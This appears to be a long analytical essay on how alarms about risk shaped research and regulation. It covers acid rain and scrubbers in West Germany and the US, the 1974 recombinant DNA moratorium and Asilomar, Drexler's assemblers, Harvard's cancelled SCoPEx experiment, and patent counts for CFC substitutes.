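The effect of acid rain on a lake depends largely on the surrounding soil, because most of the water passes through the ground first. Sulphate from the acid washes out of the soil and takes charged atoms with it. In soil with plenty of calcium, these are mainly calcium and magnesium, which do little harm. In thin, acid soil they include a lot of hydrogen and aluminium, which can kill fish. Two neighbouring lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York State received the same rain in the late 1970s, yet one was far more acid than the other.

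An earlier attempt to clean the air had made acid rain worse. To meet limits on local pollution in the 1970s, American electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, many of them over 500 feet high (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*). The air near the power stations improved, but the sulphur came down tens or hundreds of miles away.

A scrubber removes the gas before it reaches the chimney. In the usual wet design, pumps spray a mixture of water and powdered limestone through the smoke. The SO₂ dissolves and reacts with the limestone and with oxygen to form gypsum, which builders can use in plasterboard:

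CaCO₃ + SO₂ + ½O₂ + 2H₂O → CaSO₄·2H₂O + CO₂

Engineers developed scrubbers mainly because SO₂ was harming people's health near its source. In 1970 a panel of the US National Academy of Engineering already saw an "urgent need for commercial demonstration" of the best processes, according to the National Academies' *Flue Gas Desulfurization*. West Germany's first scrubber dates from 1971. Warnings about acid rain therefore did not lead to the invention, although they may have helped to spread it.

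### Twelve years of warnings

Robert Angus Smith studied acid rain in detail in 1872, and in 1881 a Norwegian scientist showed that British pollution was reaching Norway. But Menz and Seip date the wider concern to 1967, when the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén blamed pollution from Britain and central Europe for acid lakes in Sweden. He first published his findings in a daily newspaper. In 1974 the ecologists Gene Likens and Herbert Bormann warned in *Science* that acid rain had become a serious problem in the north-eastern United States. Two years later, another researcher reported acid lakes and missing trout in the Adirondacks, where no local industry could explain them.

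Sweden took its case to a United Nations conference in 1972, and Norway began an eight-year research programme. The countries producing much of the pollution were slow to respond. In 1977 an editorial in *Nature* valued Norway's lost fish at about $1 million and suggested that Britain send limestone to tip into the lakes, which would cost far less than cleaning its smoke.

In November 1979 more than 30 governments signed a convention on cross-border air pollution. According to Sprinz and Wahl in *Reversing Course*, it did not commit them to specific cuts because Britain and West Germany had resisted. A legal study, *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, concludes that governments generally responded in proportion to the damage in their own countries. Sweden, with 18,000 acidified lakes, cut its SO₂ emissions by more than 40 per cent in a decade. Odén's finding was largely correct, but twelve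 years later the main polluters were still not persuaded to clean up, probably because the fish had died in other countries' lakes.

Britain changed its position after a second research programme, which ran from 1983 to 1990. The British electricity and coal industries paid for it, so Scandinavian scientists were reluctant to join. The results were close to those Norway had published in 1980. At the programme's closing banquet, the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, promised investment in scrubbers, gas-fired power stations and low-sulphur coal. A European directive already required Britain to cut its emissions, so the research was only part of the reason for the change. The research may have mattered mainly because British officials trusted it.

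### Forest death in West Germany

West German officials prepared stricter sulphur rules in the 1970s, but economic policymakers and industry lobbyists blocked them. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government agreed with business and trade unions to put growth first. Sprinz and Wahl describe its policy on sulphur as "more research".

Meanwhile, foresters were reporting yellow needles and thinning treetops far from any factory. In 1979 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich and his colleagues published research linking such damage to SO₂. Der Spiegel's cover story *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) made the subject famous. Ulrich told the magazine that the first great forests would die within five years and could no longer be saved. The article also reported that West German rain had become more than ten times as acidic in 16 years, but it got this figure by comparing one Black Forest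 weather station in 1965 with the national average in 1981.

Von Detten, Metzger and Brüggemeier report in *Der Wald stirbt?!* that between 1983 and 1985 West Germans considered forest death the most urgent political problem after unemployment. All the large parties promised action in the 1983 election, when the Green Party first entered parliament.

On 1 July that year, a new ordinance set strict limits on emissions from large power stations. Scrubbers were already compulsory on new coal-fired plants, according to *Advanced concepts in FGD (flue gas desulfurization) technology*, but the new rules also applied to existing plants, which had until mid-1988 to comply. Voß and Friedrich (1985), in *Luftreinhaltepolitik und die zukünftige Energieversorgung*, cite a survey in which electricity companies planned to add scrubbers to plants totalling 36,400 megawatts, at a cost of more than 10 billion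 marks. The companies could move quickly because German industry had adapted scrubbers from Japan and officials had worked out much of the policy in the 1970s.

Alarm therefore helped the engineers by giving them customers. In terms of the investment rule, most of the research money had already been spent, and the ordinance made a market almost certain. The government was much less willing to restrict what people did. It refused to impose a general motorway speed limit, although a fairly large share of the public supported one, and promoted catalytic converters for cars instead.

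Forest scientists also benefited. Between 1982 and 1995 the federal government spent 465 million marks on about 850 research projects. Scientists examined more than 100 possible causes of the damage to the trees, including ozone, poor nutrition, viruses and microwaves, but never agreed on one. Many settled on the idea of a "complex disease" with several causes. Von Detten and colleagues call this idea scientifically almost worthless, because no result could refute it, but it let researchers with rival theories agree that they all needed more funding. The money also helped to create modern research on forest ecosystems, which was a real gain.

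### Did the scrubbers save the trees?

In its annual surveys, the government classed 10 per cent of the forest area as moderately damaged or worse in 1983 and 17 per cent in 1984, which at first seemed to confirm the forecast. But surveyors judged each tree by how much foliage it lacked compared with an ideal full crown, and a tree can lose 30 to 60 per cent of its foliage and still grow at an average rate.

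Nobody had carried out comparable surveys before, so it was unclear how much thinning was normal. Kandler, a botanist in Munich, notes in *The air pollution/forest decline connection* that a Bavarian forestry official had described similar levels of damage in the 1920s and blamed the heat. Some scientists had made very specific forecasts. Kandler's *Epidemiological Evaluation of the Development of Waldsterben in Germany* cites one that all the spruce and fir on permanent observation plots in Baden-Württemberg would die by 1990–92. Kandler compared the predictions with the surveys from 1984 to 1992 and found that tree deaths had not risen and the forests were growing faster than before.

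The forecast might have prompted the action that kept it from coming true, if the scrubbers arrived in time. Sulphur emissions in West Germany fell by more than 30 per cent between 1980 and 1986, so there was some improvement before Ulrich's five years ran out. But he had said it was already too late for the first forests, so the cuts cannot explain why those survived. Power stations also had until 1988 to comply.

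A more modest warning, that acid would build up in the soil and weaken trees over decades, is harder to dismiss, though Kandler rejects it too. He notes that damage did not follow changes in air pollution, and that in one large data set it was lowest on acid soils and highest on soils rich in lime. He accepts that SO₂ had killed conifers near the Ruhr's factories and on the Czech border. Von Detten and colleagues say that forest scientists still disagree about whether large areas would have died without the sulphur cuts, and that both sides have serious arguments. The forecast of rapid collapse was wrong, but nobody knows how much gradual damage the scrubbers prevented.

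### Ten years of study in the United States

In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to study acid rain for ten years. It cost $500 million, according to Reason's *No Pap*. Its tasks included assessing ways to control emissions, but 16 of its 27 technical reports dealt with the effects of acid rain. Seven of these covered lakes and streams, and only two covered human health.

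NAPAP found that acid rain caused most of the acidity in eastern lakes and streams, but that only 4 per cent of the lakes sampled were acid. It found no evidence that acid rain was harming crops. Forest damage was limited and had several causes. *Reason* concluded that acid rain wasn't much of a problem, but the national figure doesn't show how concentrated the damage was. In the Adirondacks, 10 per cent of the lake area had a pH below 6, and roughly the same share had poor fish populations. In Norway, thousands of lakes had lost their fish.

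NAPAP published an interim assessment in 1987, but the final one came out only after Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to control acid rain. People still disagree about whether the research helped. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* treats the law as NAPAP's legacy. Menz and Seip write that most people considered the science first-rate, but that it influenced policy less than they might have expected, partly because NAPAP did not release findings regularly.

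NAPAP may also have given politicians a reason to wait. Members of Congress introduced bills on acid rain every year in the 1980s, and Ronald Reagan's administration opposed them because it wanted more research first. This account comes from Kulp, who had been NAPAP's research director and shared the administration's caution. He also says Congress was divided over who would pay and which coal-mining regions would lose business, so the bills might have failed even without NAPAP.

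The law passed after George H. W. Bush, who had made a campaign promise on the issue, became president. Schmalensee and Stavins explain that policymakers chose the size of the cut mainly by looking for the point where further cuts would become much more expensive. They also wanted a number large enough to satisfy environmental groups and keep Bush's promise. They could not properly weigh costs against benefits because, even after a decade of research, there were no credible estimates of the benefits of different targets. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, an evaluation of NAPAP, also found important gaps in the evidence most relevant to the decision. NAPAP clearly improved the science, but it probably had little effect on how much sulphur the law removed.

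The government was also funding technical remedies. Reagan had agreed with Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, that the United States would invest $5 billion in cleaner coal technology, ten times the cost of NAPAP, with industry expected to pay a share. One resulting method turned coal into gas before burning it and could remove more than 99 per cent of the SO₂. By 1990 Kulp considered nearly all the new methods proven at commercial scale. He opposed Bush's bill partly because its short deadlines would force companies to fit ordinary scrubbers to old plants instead of adopting the new methods.

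### The sulphur cap

The 1990 law aimed to reduce annual SO₂ emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. It began with the 263 most polluting generating units in 1995 and covered about 3,200 units from 2000, with a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year. The government gave each power station permits, called allowances, to emit one ton each. Companies could buy, sell or save allowances. They had to measure their emissions continuously and pay a fine of $2,000 for every ton they emitted without an allowance.

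An example with invented numbers shows why trading saves money. Suppose two power stations must each cut 10,000 tons, and cutting a ton costs $100 at one and $500 at the other. If each makes its own cuts, the total cost is $6 million. If the cheaper station cuts 20,000 tons and sells its spare allowances to the other, the total is $2 million, and the air is just as clean. At a price of $300 an allowance, the seller makes a profit of $2 million on the extra cuts and the buyer saves $2 million.

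Emissions from power stations fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, even though the stations generated 25 per cent more electricity from coal. Kulp had expected the law to cost $4 billion to $7 billion a year, but Schmalensee and Stavins collected estimates ranging from $0.5 billion to $2 billion. They credit trading for part of the saving, and cite the economist David Popp's work on scrubber patents as evidence that trading also encouraged invention.

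Rail deregulation, which was unrelated to acid rain, also kept the cost low. Laws passed by Congress in 1976 and 1980 let railways set their own prices, and the cost of moving low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest then fell by more than half. As this coal became cheaper, power stations burned more of it, and their emissions were already falling before the programme started. Deregulation accounts for about a third of the reductions in the early years, so part of the reduction would have happened without any warning.

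Most power stations made their first cuts by changing fuel. Stations that relied mainly on switching to low-sulphur coal or mixing it with their usual supply produced 59 per cent of the early reductions. Scrubbers, fitted to about a tenth of the units, produced 28 per cent. The advanced coal technologies must have contributed very little at this stage, despite the large sums promised for them.

| | West Germany | United States |
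|---|---|---|
| Main research programme | 465 million marks, 1982–95 | About $500 million over ten years from 1980 |
| Controls on existing power stations | Ordered in 1983 | Passed in 1990 |
| Deadline | Mid-1988 | 1995 for the dirtiest units, 2000 for most others |
| Main method at first | Scrubbers | Low-sulphur coal |
| Fall in SO₂ emissions | More than 30 per cent from all sources, 1980–86 | 36 per cent from power stations, 1990–2004 |

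West Germany moved faster than the United States but seems to have paid much more per ton. Voß and Friedrich expected the planned measures to prevent about 2.25 million tonnes of SO₂ a year, and their cost estimates add up to 7 to 9 billion marks a year. That is more than $1,000 a tonne at the exchange rates of the time, while the American programme cost a few hundred dollars a ton at most. Voß and Friedrich were critics of the government's haste, and their figure is a forecast, so the real cost may have been lower.

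### Health benefits

Airborne sulphur also forms tiny sulphate particles, less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, that people breathe deep into their lungs. In 1990 Kulp wrote that the evidence suggested the effect on health was "not very significant". Evidence of serious harm from fine particles grew quickly over the next decade. Schmalensee and Stavins give these estimates of the American programme's annual benefits and costs, in US dollars at 2000 prices:

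| | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | 50–100 |
| Less illness | 3–7 |
| Clearer views | 4–6 |
| Lakes, forests and other ecosystems | 0.5 |
| Total cost of the programme | 0.5–2 |

Schmalensee and Stavins put the health share at more than 95 per cent of all benefits, though the figures in the table suggest about 90 per cent. Either way, the benefit to lakes and forests was probably smaller than the cost, partly because acidified ecosystems recovered more slowly than scientists had expected. They conclude that the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason".

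They also overstate the case by calling the health benefits completely unanticipated. Smog had killed thousands of people in London in 1952, and governments had first regulated SO₂ to protect health. *Der Spiegel*'s 1981 article warned that sulphur threatened the health of tens of thousands of Germans, a claim that has held up much better than the one about forests. But scientists had not yet shown how much harm fine particles did at ordinary concentrations, far from the chimneys.

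NAPAP might have found this out sooner if it had put more effort into health. Congress had created it because people were worried about lakes and forests, so most of its researchers studied those. If the programme did delay the law, the delay cost far more than the research, since even the lowest estimate puts one year of the law's full benefits at more than 50 times NAPAP's entire budget.

An exaggerated warning therefore probably did produce a good result in West Germany. The American estimates do not apply directly there, but Germans breathed the same kind of particles, and many of them lived close to power stations. Years of accurate warnings about Scandinavian lakes and city smog had not persuaded the government to clean up existing plants. The false forecast at least brought that decision forward. The forecasters did not immediately lose their credibility either, since 24 per cent of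 West Germans still thought in 1988 that the forests were beyond saving.

But this was largely luck, because the gas that scientists blamed for killing trees also harmed people. Ulrich had also called for immediately liming all the damaged forests. In a later experiment on an 80-year-old spruce plantation, researchers limed some plots and watered others with artificial acid rain for six years. After eight years, the acid-treated trees looked slightly better than the untreated ones, and the limed trees looked slightly worse.

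## Comparison cases: recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and solar geoengineering

People mostly remember the famine, ozone and acid rain warnings as stories that ended well. Few people feared dwarf wheat or scrubbers, so those who developed them seldom had to defend them. In the next three cases, the people who raised the alarm had a different relationship to the researchers. Molecular biologists warned about their own experiments in 1974. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a new kind of manufacturing and also warned that it could get out of control. In solar geoengineering, many campaigners feared the remedy and stopped an experiment.

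### Biologists halt their own work

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists found enzymes that cut DNA and leave "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces cut by the same enzyme will join. They could splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the gene whenever it divided.

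Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz hoped to grow the combined DNA in *E. coli*. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack called Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in people. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment. Later in the 1970s Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American work of this kind.

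In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made recombining DNA much easier. Biologists began telephoning Berg for materials, and he found that some had not thought about safety at all, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid.

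Berg and colleagues admitted that they were judging a potential risk, not a demonstrated one. They wanted the halt to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. They also proposed work to address the risk, asking NIH to set up a committee to oversee hazard tests, develop containment methods and write guidelines, and calling for an international meeting.

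Scientists everywhere complied with the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on "biological containment". Until then the participants had mainly discussed sealed laboratories. Brenner wanted them also to use organisms that could not survive if they escaped. By the next morning, a group who studied viruses that infect bacteria had designed a safer virus on paper.

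Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported that the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed a weakened *E. coli* that would self-destruct outside the laboratory, and volunteered to build it. A patent covering the weakened strains, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, describes mutations that make the cells fragile. This fragility was useful for research as well as safety, because DNA is easier to recover from cells that burst easily.

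NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers (P4), and three levels of biological containment. The middle biological level required strains expected to have only one survivor per 100 million bacteria outside the laboratory.

### What the rules cost

The halt lasted about seven months, because an NIH committee adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules the day after the conference. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, calls it a two-year moratorium, dating the return to work from the 1976 guidelines.

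The containment rules probably caused more delay than the halt did. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar scheme severely limited experiments and so made it harder to find out how large the risks were. Berg's group had asked for hazard tests in 1974, but *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that NIH did not publish a proposed plan for a risk-assessment programme until April 1979.

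Stern describes how the rules affected three teams trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. Researchers at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) wanted to copy the natural human gene, which required P4 containment. Almost no laboratory outside the military had it. The Harvard group borrowed space for a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. A UCSF researcher went to France, where the rules were slightly looser, and failed partly because his materials became contaminated on the way.

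The third team worked for Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976. It built the gene from chemicals, and the guidelines did not cover synthetic genes, so its researchers could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. The team was the first to make human insulin. The rules gave this method a large advantage, but Stern does not think they decided the race, since the UCSF researcher would have finished after Genentech even if his French experiments had worked. The university teams had chosen the natural gene partly because it would teach them more biology.

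LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the field lost two or three years at most. He mainly blames the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines. By 1977 scientists at a meeting had dismissed the idea that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, might turn into a dangerous germ, but NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. It then moved quickly, easing the requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used, in January 1980 and exempting work with that strain in July 1981.

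The warning also took up a lot of the scientists' time. News reports about Asilomar alarmed the public, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. None became law, but Berg spent years testifying and writing letters, and Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time on the subject from 1976 to 1978. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter and later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted it, he would not say what he would do if given the choice again.

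None of this did the field lasting damage. By 1980 NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, and Genentech's shares doubled in value as soon as they began trading that October. In *Recombinant DNA*, Yih put the combined paper value of four young genetic engineering companies at more than $500 million. Investors had other reasons for enthusiasm, including a Supreme Court ruling in June 1980 that companies could patent living organisms made by genetic engineering. The growth shows that a warning and strict temporary rules don't necessarily cripple a promising field, but it doesn't show that they helped.

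Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, argue that scientists' warnings about recombinant DNA helped. They say scientists benefited from being open because officials accepted guidelines that could be loosened as knowledge grew, and Congress passed no restrictive law. Both had helped to organise Asilomar, so they had a stake in this conclusion. Congress would probably have considered a law even if biologists had said nothing, because the technique was spreading fast and science journalists were already writing about its dangers. An outsider's warning, or an accident, might have led to harsher rules that scientists had less power to change.

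Berg and Singer also report that biologists carried out millions of experiments over 20 years without any documented harm to public health. So the danger seems to have been far smaller than many feared, and the weakened strains protected people from very little. But the scientists who had raised the alarm were unusually willing to say so. Curtiss came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for looser rules, according to the National Library of Medicine. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. These scientists had wanted to get on with their research all along, so they had good reason to notice reassuring evidence.

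### Drexler and the replicators

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines too small to see that would build things by joining molecules in a chosen order. If assemblers could also copy themselves, manufacturing would become extremely cheap. But a machine that copies itself from common materials might not stop. After 30 doublings, one replicator would become more than a billion, and Drexler warned that runaway replicators could destroy life on Earth, a possibility that became known as "grey goo". He continued to support the technology and helped found the Foresight Institute to prepare for it.

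The warning reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* magazine that some research might be too dangerous to pursue. The article was awkward for American nanotechnologists because the government was just starting a large programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Most of these researchers were working on new materials, electronics and medicines, and had no plans to build a self-copying machine.

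Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, had urged Congress to fund nanotechnology. In 2001 he argued that assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to hold many atoms at once. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Putting every atom in place, he said, would take "magic fingers". The Foresight Institute replied that no technical proposal had ever included such fingers.

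The two men debated this in print in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler hoped to make. Drexler answered that his assemblers would use mechanical devices to bring molecules together and would need neither fingers nor enzymes. Smalley also accused Drexler and those around him of frightening children.

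By then American policy excluded molecular assembly, according to KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), and Drexler complained that this was hampering discussion. According to The New Atlantis (2004), industry representatives were dismissing his ideas as "fantasies", but politicians who thought about nanotechnology's industrial potential had in mind his molecular manufacturing rather than products such as stain-resistant trousers. If that is right, Drexler's promises helped raise money for a field that then excluded him.

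Drexler's warning may have lost him the funding. Smalley's remark about children shows that the alarm bothered him, and anyone defending a new federal programme in 2000 had good reason to distance it from grey goo. The quickest way to calm the public was to say that assemblers could not exist.

But chemists also had a simpler reason not to fund Drexler. They did not think his machines would work. *Scientific American* had published a sceptical article about him in 1996, four years before Joy's essay. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems could do, and favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. Drexler had calculations and designs, but nothing close to a working assembler. Grant reviewers would probably have turned down most of his programme even if he had never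 mentioned replicators.

Chemists' doubts were probably enough on their own to keep Drexler's programme from getting much money, and the recombinant DNA case supports this explanation. Public fear of engineered bacteria was at least as strong as fear of grey goo, and it led to hearings in Congress, yet NIH kept funding the research because biologists knew that the technique worked. The alarm over grey goo may explain why a Nobel laureate bothered to attack the programme in public, and why supporters of mainstream nanotechnology were so keen to disown it.

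Anyone who wanted to make assemblers safe had nothing to work on if assemblers were impossible, and no laboratory could yet test a safeguard if they were possible but decades away.

### The experiment Harvard gave up

Solar geoengineering would most likely involve spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2014 Harvard researchers proposed a small outdoor test, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). According to SRM360's *SCoPEx*, they planned to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material from a balloon and observe how the particles mixed and spread, to improve computer simulations. So little material could not have noticeably affected the climate.

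The team first wanted to test its balloon and equipment over northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. An independent advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until it had consulted the Swedish public, including Indigenous people. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the project, said it fully supported this, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. In March 2024 Harvard announced that Frank Keutsch, the lead researcher, was no longer pursuing the experiment. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents.

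Few of the opponents' reasons concerned the balloon. Many feared moral hazard, meaning that governments would cut emissions less if they expected a cheap way to cool the planet. The Saami Council also worried that a country might begin spraying on a large scale and then stop. Greenhouse gases would have kept building up during the spraying, so the warming that the particles had hidden would arrive within a few years. People in the Arctic would have to cope with the consequences of a decision made elsewhere.

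Opponents also objected over consent. The Indigenous Environmental Network's *Indigenous Peoples Celebrate End of Harvard's Geoengineering Experiment SCoPEx* (2024) accuses the project of consistently choosing Indigenous peoples' territories as test sites. The campaigners quoted in Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) saw the cancellation as part of a wider fight against making solar geoengineering seem legitimate. From their point of view, it made sense to oppose even a harmless test, because a technology that is unacceptable at full scale is easiest to stop before universities and governments have invested in it.

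Researchers can reply that somebody may use the technology anyway, perhaps in an emergency, and that it would then be better to know what it does. The test might also have produced evidence against spraying, for example if the particles had clumped together or behaved differently than in the simulations. But it could not have settled whether such research weakens emissions cuts.

The campaign stopped SCoPEx, but research in the field continued. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, now has a £56.8 million programme, Exploring Climate Cooling, which funds studies of governance as well as science (ARIA, *Who decides?*, 2026). David Keith, who had started SCoPEx with Keutsch, moved to the University of Chicago and set up a climate engineering programme that offers research fellowships and faculty grants. It was due to present its work at a large scientific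 conference this month (CSEi, 2026). Jessica Wan, a climate scientist, says in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) that the subject was "pretty taboo for a long time" because people saw it as a way to deter emissions cuts.

Alarm about climate change has presumably both helped these researchers raise money and motivated many of the campaigners who oppose them. The opposition may have done harm despite the new money. SCoPEx spent about ten years without releasing any particles, and some researchers may have avoided the subject after seeing what happened to the project.

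The opposition may also have affected who does the research. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that governments and private companies increasingly seem to be pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage. In November Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. Harvard had announced its plans years ahead and given an outside committee a say in them, which made the experiment easy to stop. Campaigners have much less information to use against a company that keeps its plans secret. Nobody has shown that the Harvard campaign pushed work into private hands, but groups that want open research have reason to worry that opposing openly planned experiments will discourage openness.

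### Could researchers satisfy the people who were worried?

| | Who raised the alarm | What they asked researchers to do | What they feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The researchers | Test the hazards, contain the organisms, write rules | Accidents during the research |
| Molecular nanotechnology | The main advocate of the technology, then others | Prepare for machines that did not exist, or give up some research | The finished technology |
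| Solar geoengineering | Environmental and Indigenous groups | Stop | The remedy and its political effects |

The biologists who gave the 1974 warning knew the techniques and wanted to use them, which clearly helped. They could propose a weakened bacterium because they knew how to make one. But the people who solve a problem do not have to be the ones who warned about it. Many of the chemists who replaced CFCs worked for companies that had disputed the warning, yet they knew what kind of substitute to look for, and few people objected to their finding one.

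Whether the researchers could do anything about the fear seems to have mattered more. Berg's group said what would end the halt, and biologists could meet those conditions by doing experiments and building safer strains. Keutsch's team could not have done the same, because even with perfect measurements of how particles spread, the Saami Council would not have known who would control the spraying, and no one would have been reassured that governments would keep cutting emissions. Some people who work on AI safety expect similar trouble from activists who oppose all AI research.

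Three cases are too few to prove this, and they differ in other ways. NIH wrote the DNA rules and paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the rules without a law and relax them when the evidence changed. No single body had that power over geoengineering. Most chemists did not believe in Drexler's programme, so even a warning with clear and achievable conditions would probably not have won him their support.

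## Patent and publication counts before and after regulation

Economists try to estimate what solvers would have done without a rule by comparing counts of patents and scientific articles for technologies the rule affected with counts for similar technologies it did not affect. Their clearest results show that solvers invent much more once a rule exists or looks likely. Cases in which alarm rose and no rule followed are harder to find, although news of overdoses from medical scanners in 2009 comes close.

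### Comparing two changes

Patents on CFC substitutes might have increased after the Montreal Protocol of 1987 simply because chemical companies were patenting more of everything. A method called difference-in-differences deals with this by using a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patents on each substitute rise from 5 a year before the treaty to 30 a year afterwards, while patents on similar chemicals outside the treaty rise from 5 to 9. Without the treaty, patents on the substitutes would presumably have risen by 4 as well. The estimated effect of the treaty is therefore

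(30 − 5) − (9 − 5) = 21 patents a year

Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the rule, but they can't directly check whether the groups would have changed by the same amount without it. The comparison also fails if the rule affects both groups. If companies moved chemists from other projects to work on CFC substitutes, patents on the other chemicals would fall, and the estimate would wrongly include that loss as extra invention.

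### Fourteen molecules

Dugoua applied this method to the 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents. A computer program collected every name for each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names) and searched for them in American patents and Elsevier journals. It found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

The comparison group came from a US list of hazardous air pollutants, which are toxic industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde. They have many of the same kinds of uses as the substitutes but no connection with ozone. Dugoua chose the 28 whose earlier trends were closest to those of the substitutes, and adjusted for the topics the documents discussed.

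About 40 per cent of the patents on substitutes mention more than one of the 14 molecules, so this method counts them more than once. Dugoua therefore made a second estimate that treated the 14 as a single group and counted each patent once. It compared the group with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other chemicals, with weights chosen so that the average closely matched the substitutes before the treaty. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect. To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, Dugoua repeated the calculation for each of the other chemicals as if the treaty had applied to it, and few showed a gap as large.

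| | Patents | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference-in-differences** | | |
| Yearly average per substitute before the treaty | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Extra per substitute per year after it | 21 | 13 |
| Increase | Almost 400% | 576% |
| Statistically significant from | 1989 | 1990 |
| **Synthetic control** | | |
| Extra per year for all 14 together | 84 | 49 |
| Increase | 135% | 177% |
| Statistically significant from | 1989 | 1992 |

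Dugoua's introduction gives the increase in articles as 500 per cent. The synthetic control figures are probably the better guide to how much new work appeared, because adding up 21 extra patents a year for each of 14 molecules gives 294 a year but counts many patents more than once. Even by the lower estimate, patenting more than doubled within about five years.

There is little sign that work on the substitutes crowded out research on the comparison chemicals. Three-quarters of the organisations with patents on the substitutes had never patented anything on the main comparison chemicals.

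Not every patent that mentions a substitute is an attempt to replace CFCs in refrigerators or foam. The most cited one describes an asthma spray that uses HFC-134a to deliver the drug. Still, passing references do not explain the increase, because the results held when Dugoua gave more weight to documents that mentioned a molecule many times.

### The flat years before the treaty

Patent and publication counts stayed low and roughly flat through the boycott of spray cans, the aerosol ban and the discovery of the ozone hole, and increased after 1987. The earlier years matter as much as the increase for judging the effect of warnings, because if alarm alone had been enough to set off a large research effort, the counts should have risen then.

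Two gaps in the data weaken the flat counts as evidence. First, the patent series starts in 1976, two years after Molina and Rowland's paper, so it cannot show whether patenting rose when the warning first appeared. The article series starts in 1970 and rises slightly, by roughly one extra article per substitute every six years. Second, none of the 14 molecules was intended mainly for spray cans, the product that consumers were boycotting, so the counts would not include a burst of work on pumps and other propellants.

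Patent counts also miss early research. DuPont was working on HFC-134a in the 1970s, yet the molecule appeared in only about one patent a year before 1987 and about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. The investment rule would predict that counts stay flat while a company quietly studies a few compounds, then climb once a treaty exists.

Dugoua also tested whether consumer pressure could explain the increase after 1987. Companies needed the EPA's permission for each use of a substitute in the United States, and the agency listed 1,001 such requests. Dugoua used these to identify six substitutes that consumers would never encounter, such as those used in large industrial chillers or for precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of them rose sharply too. Patents on the substitutes that consumers did encounter rose more, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for the documents' subjects.

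This is good evidence against the idea that companies were mainly trying to please worried shoppers. But public fear could still have had other effects, since voters who never buy an industrial chiller can still want the government to ban the chemical inside it.

### Were companies hiding substitutes?

According to a popular account, industry accepted the Montreal Protocol because companies already had substitutes. If so, the treaty merely led companies to disclose inventions they had already finished, and the rise in patents is weak evidence of new research.

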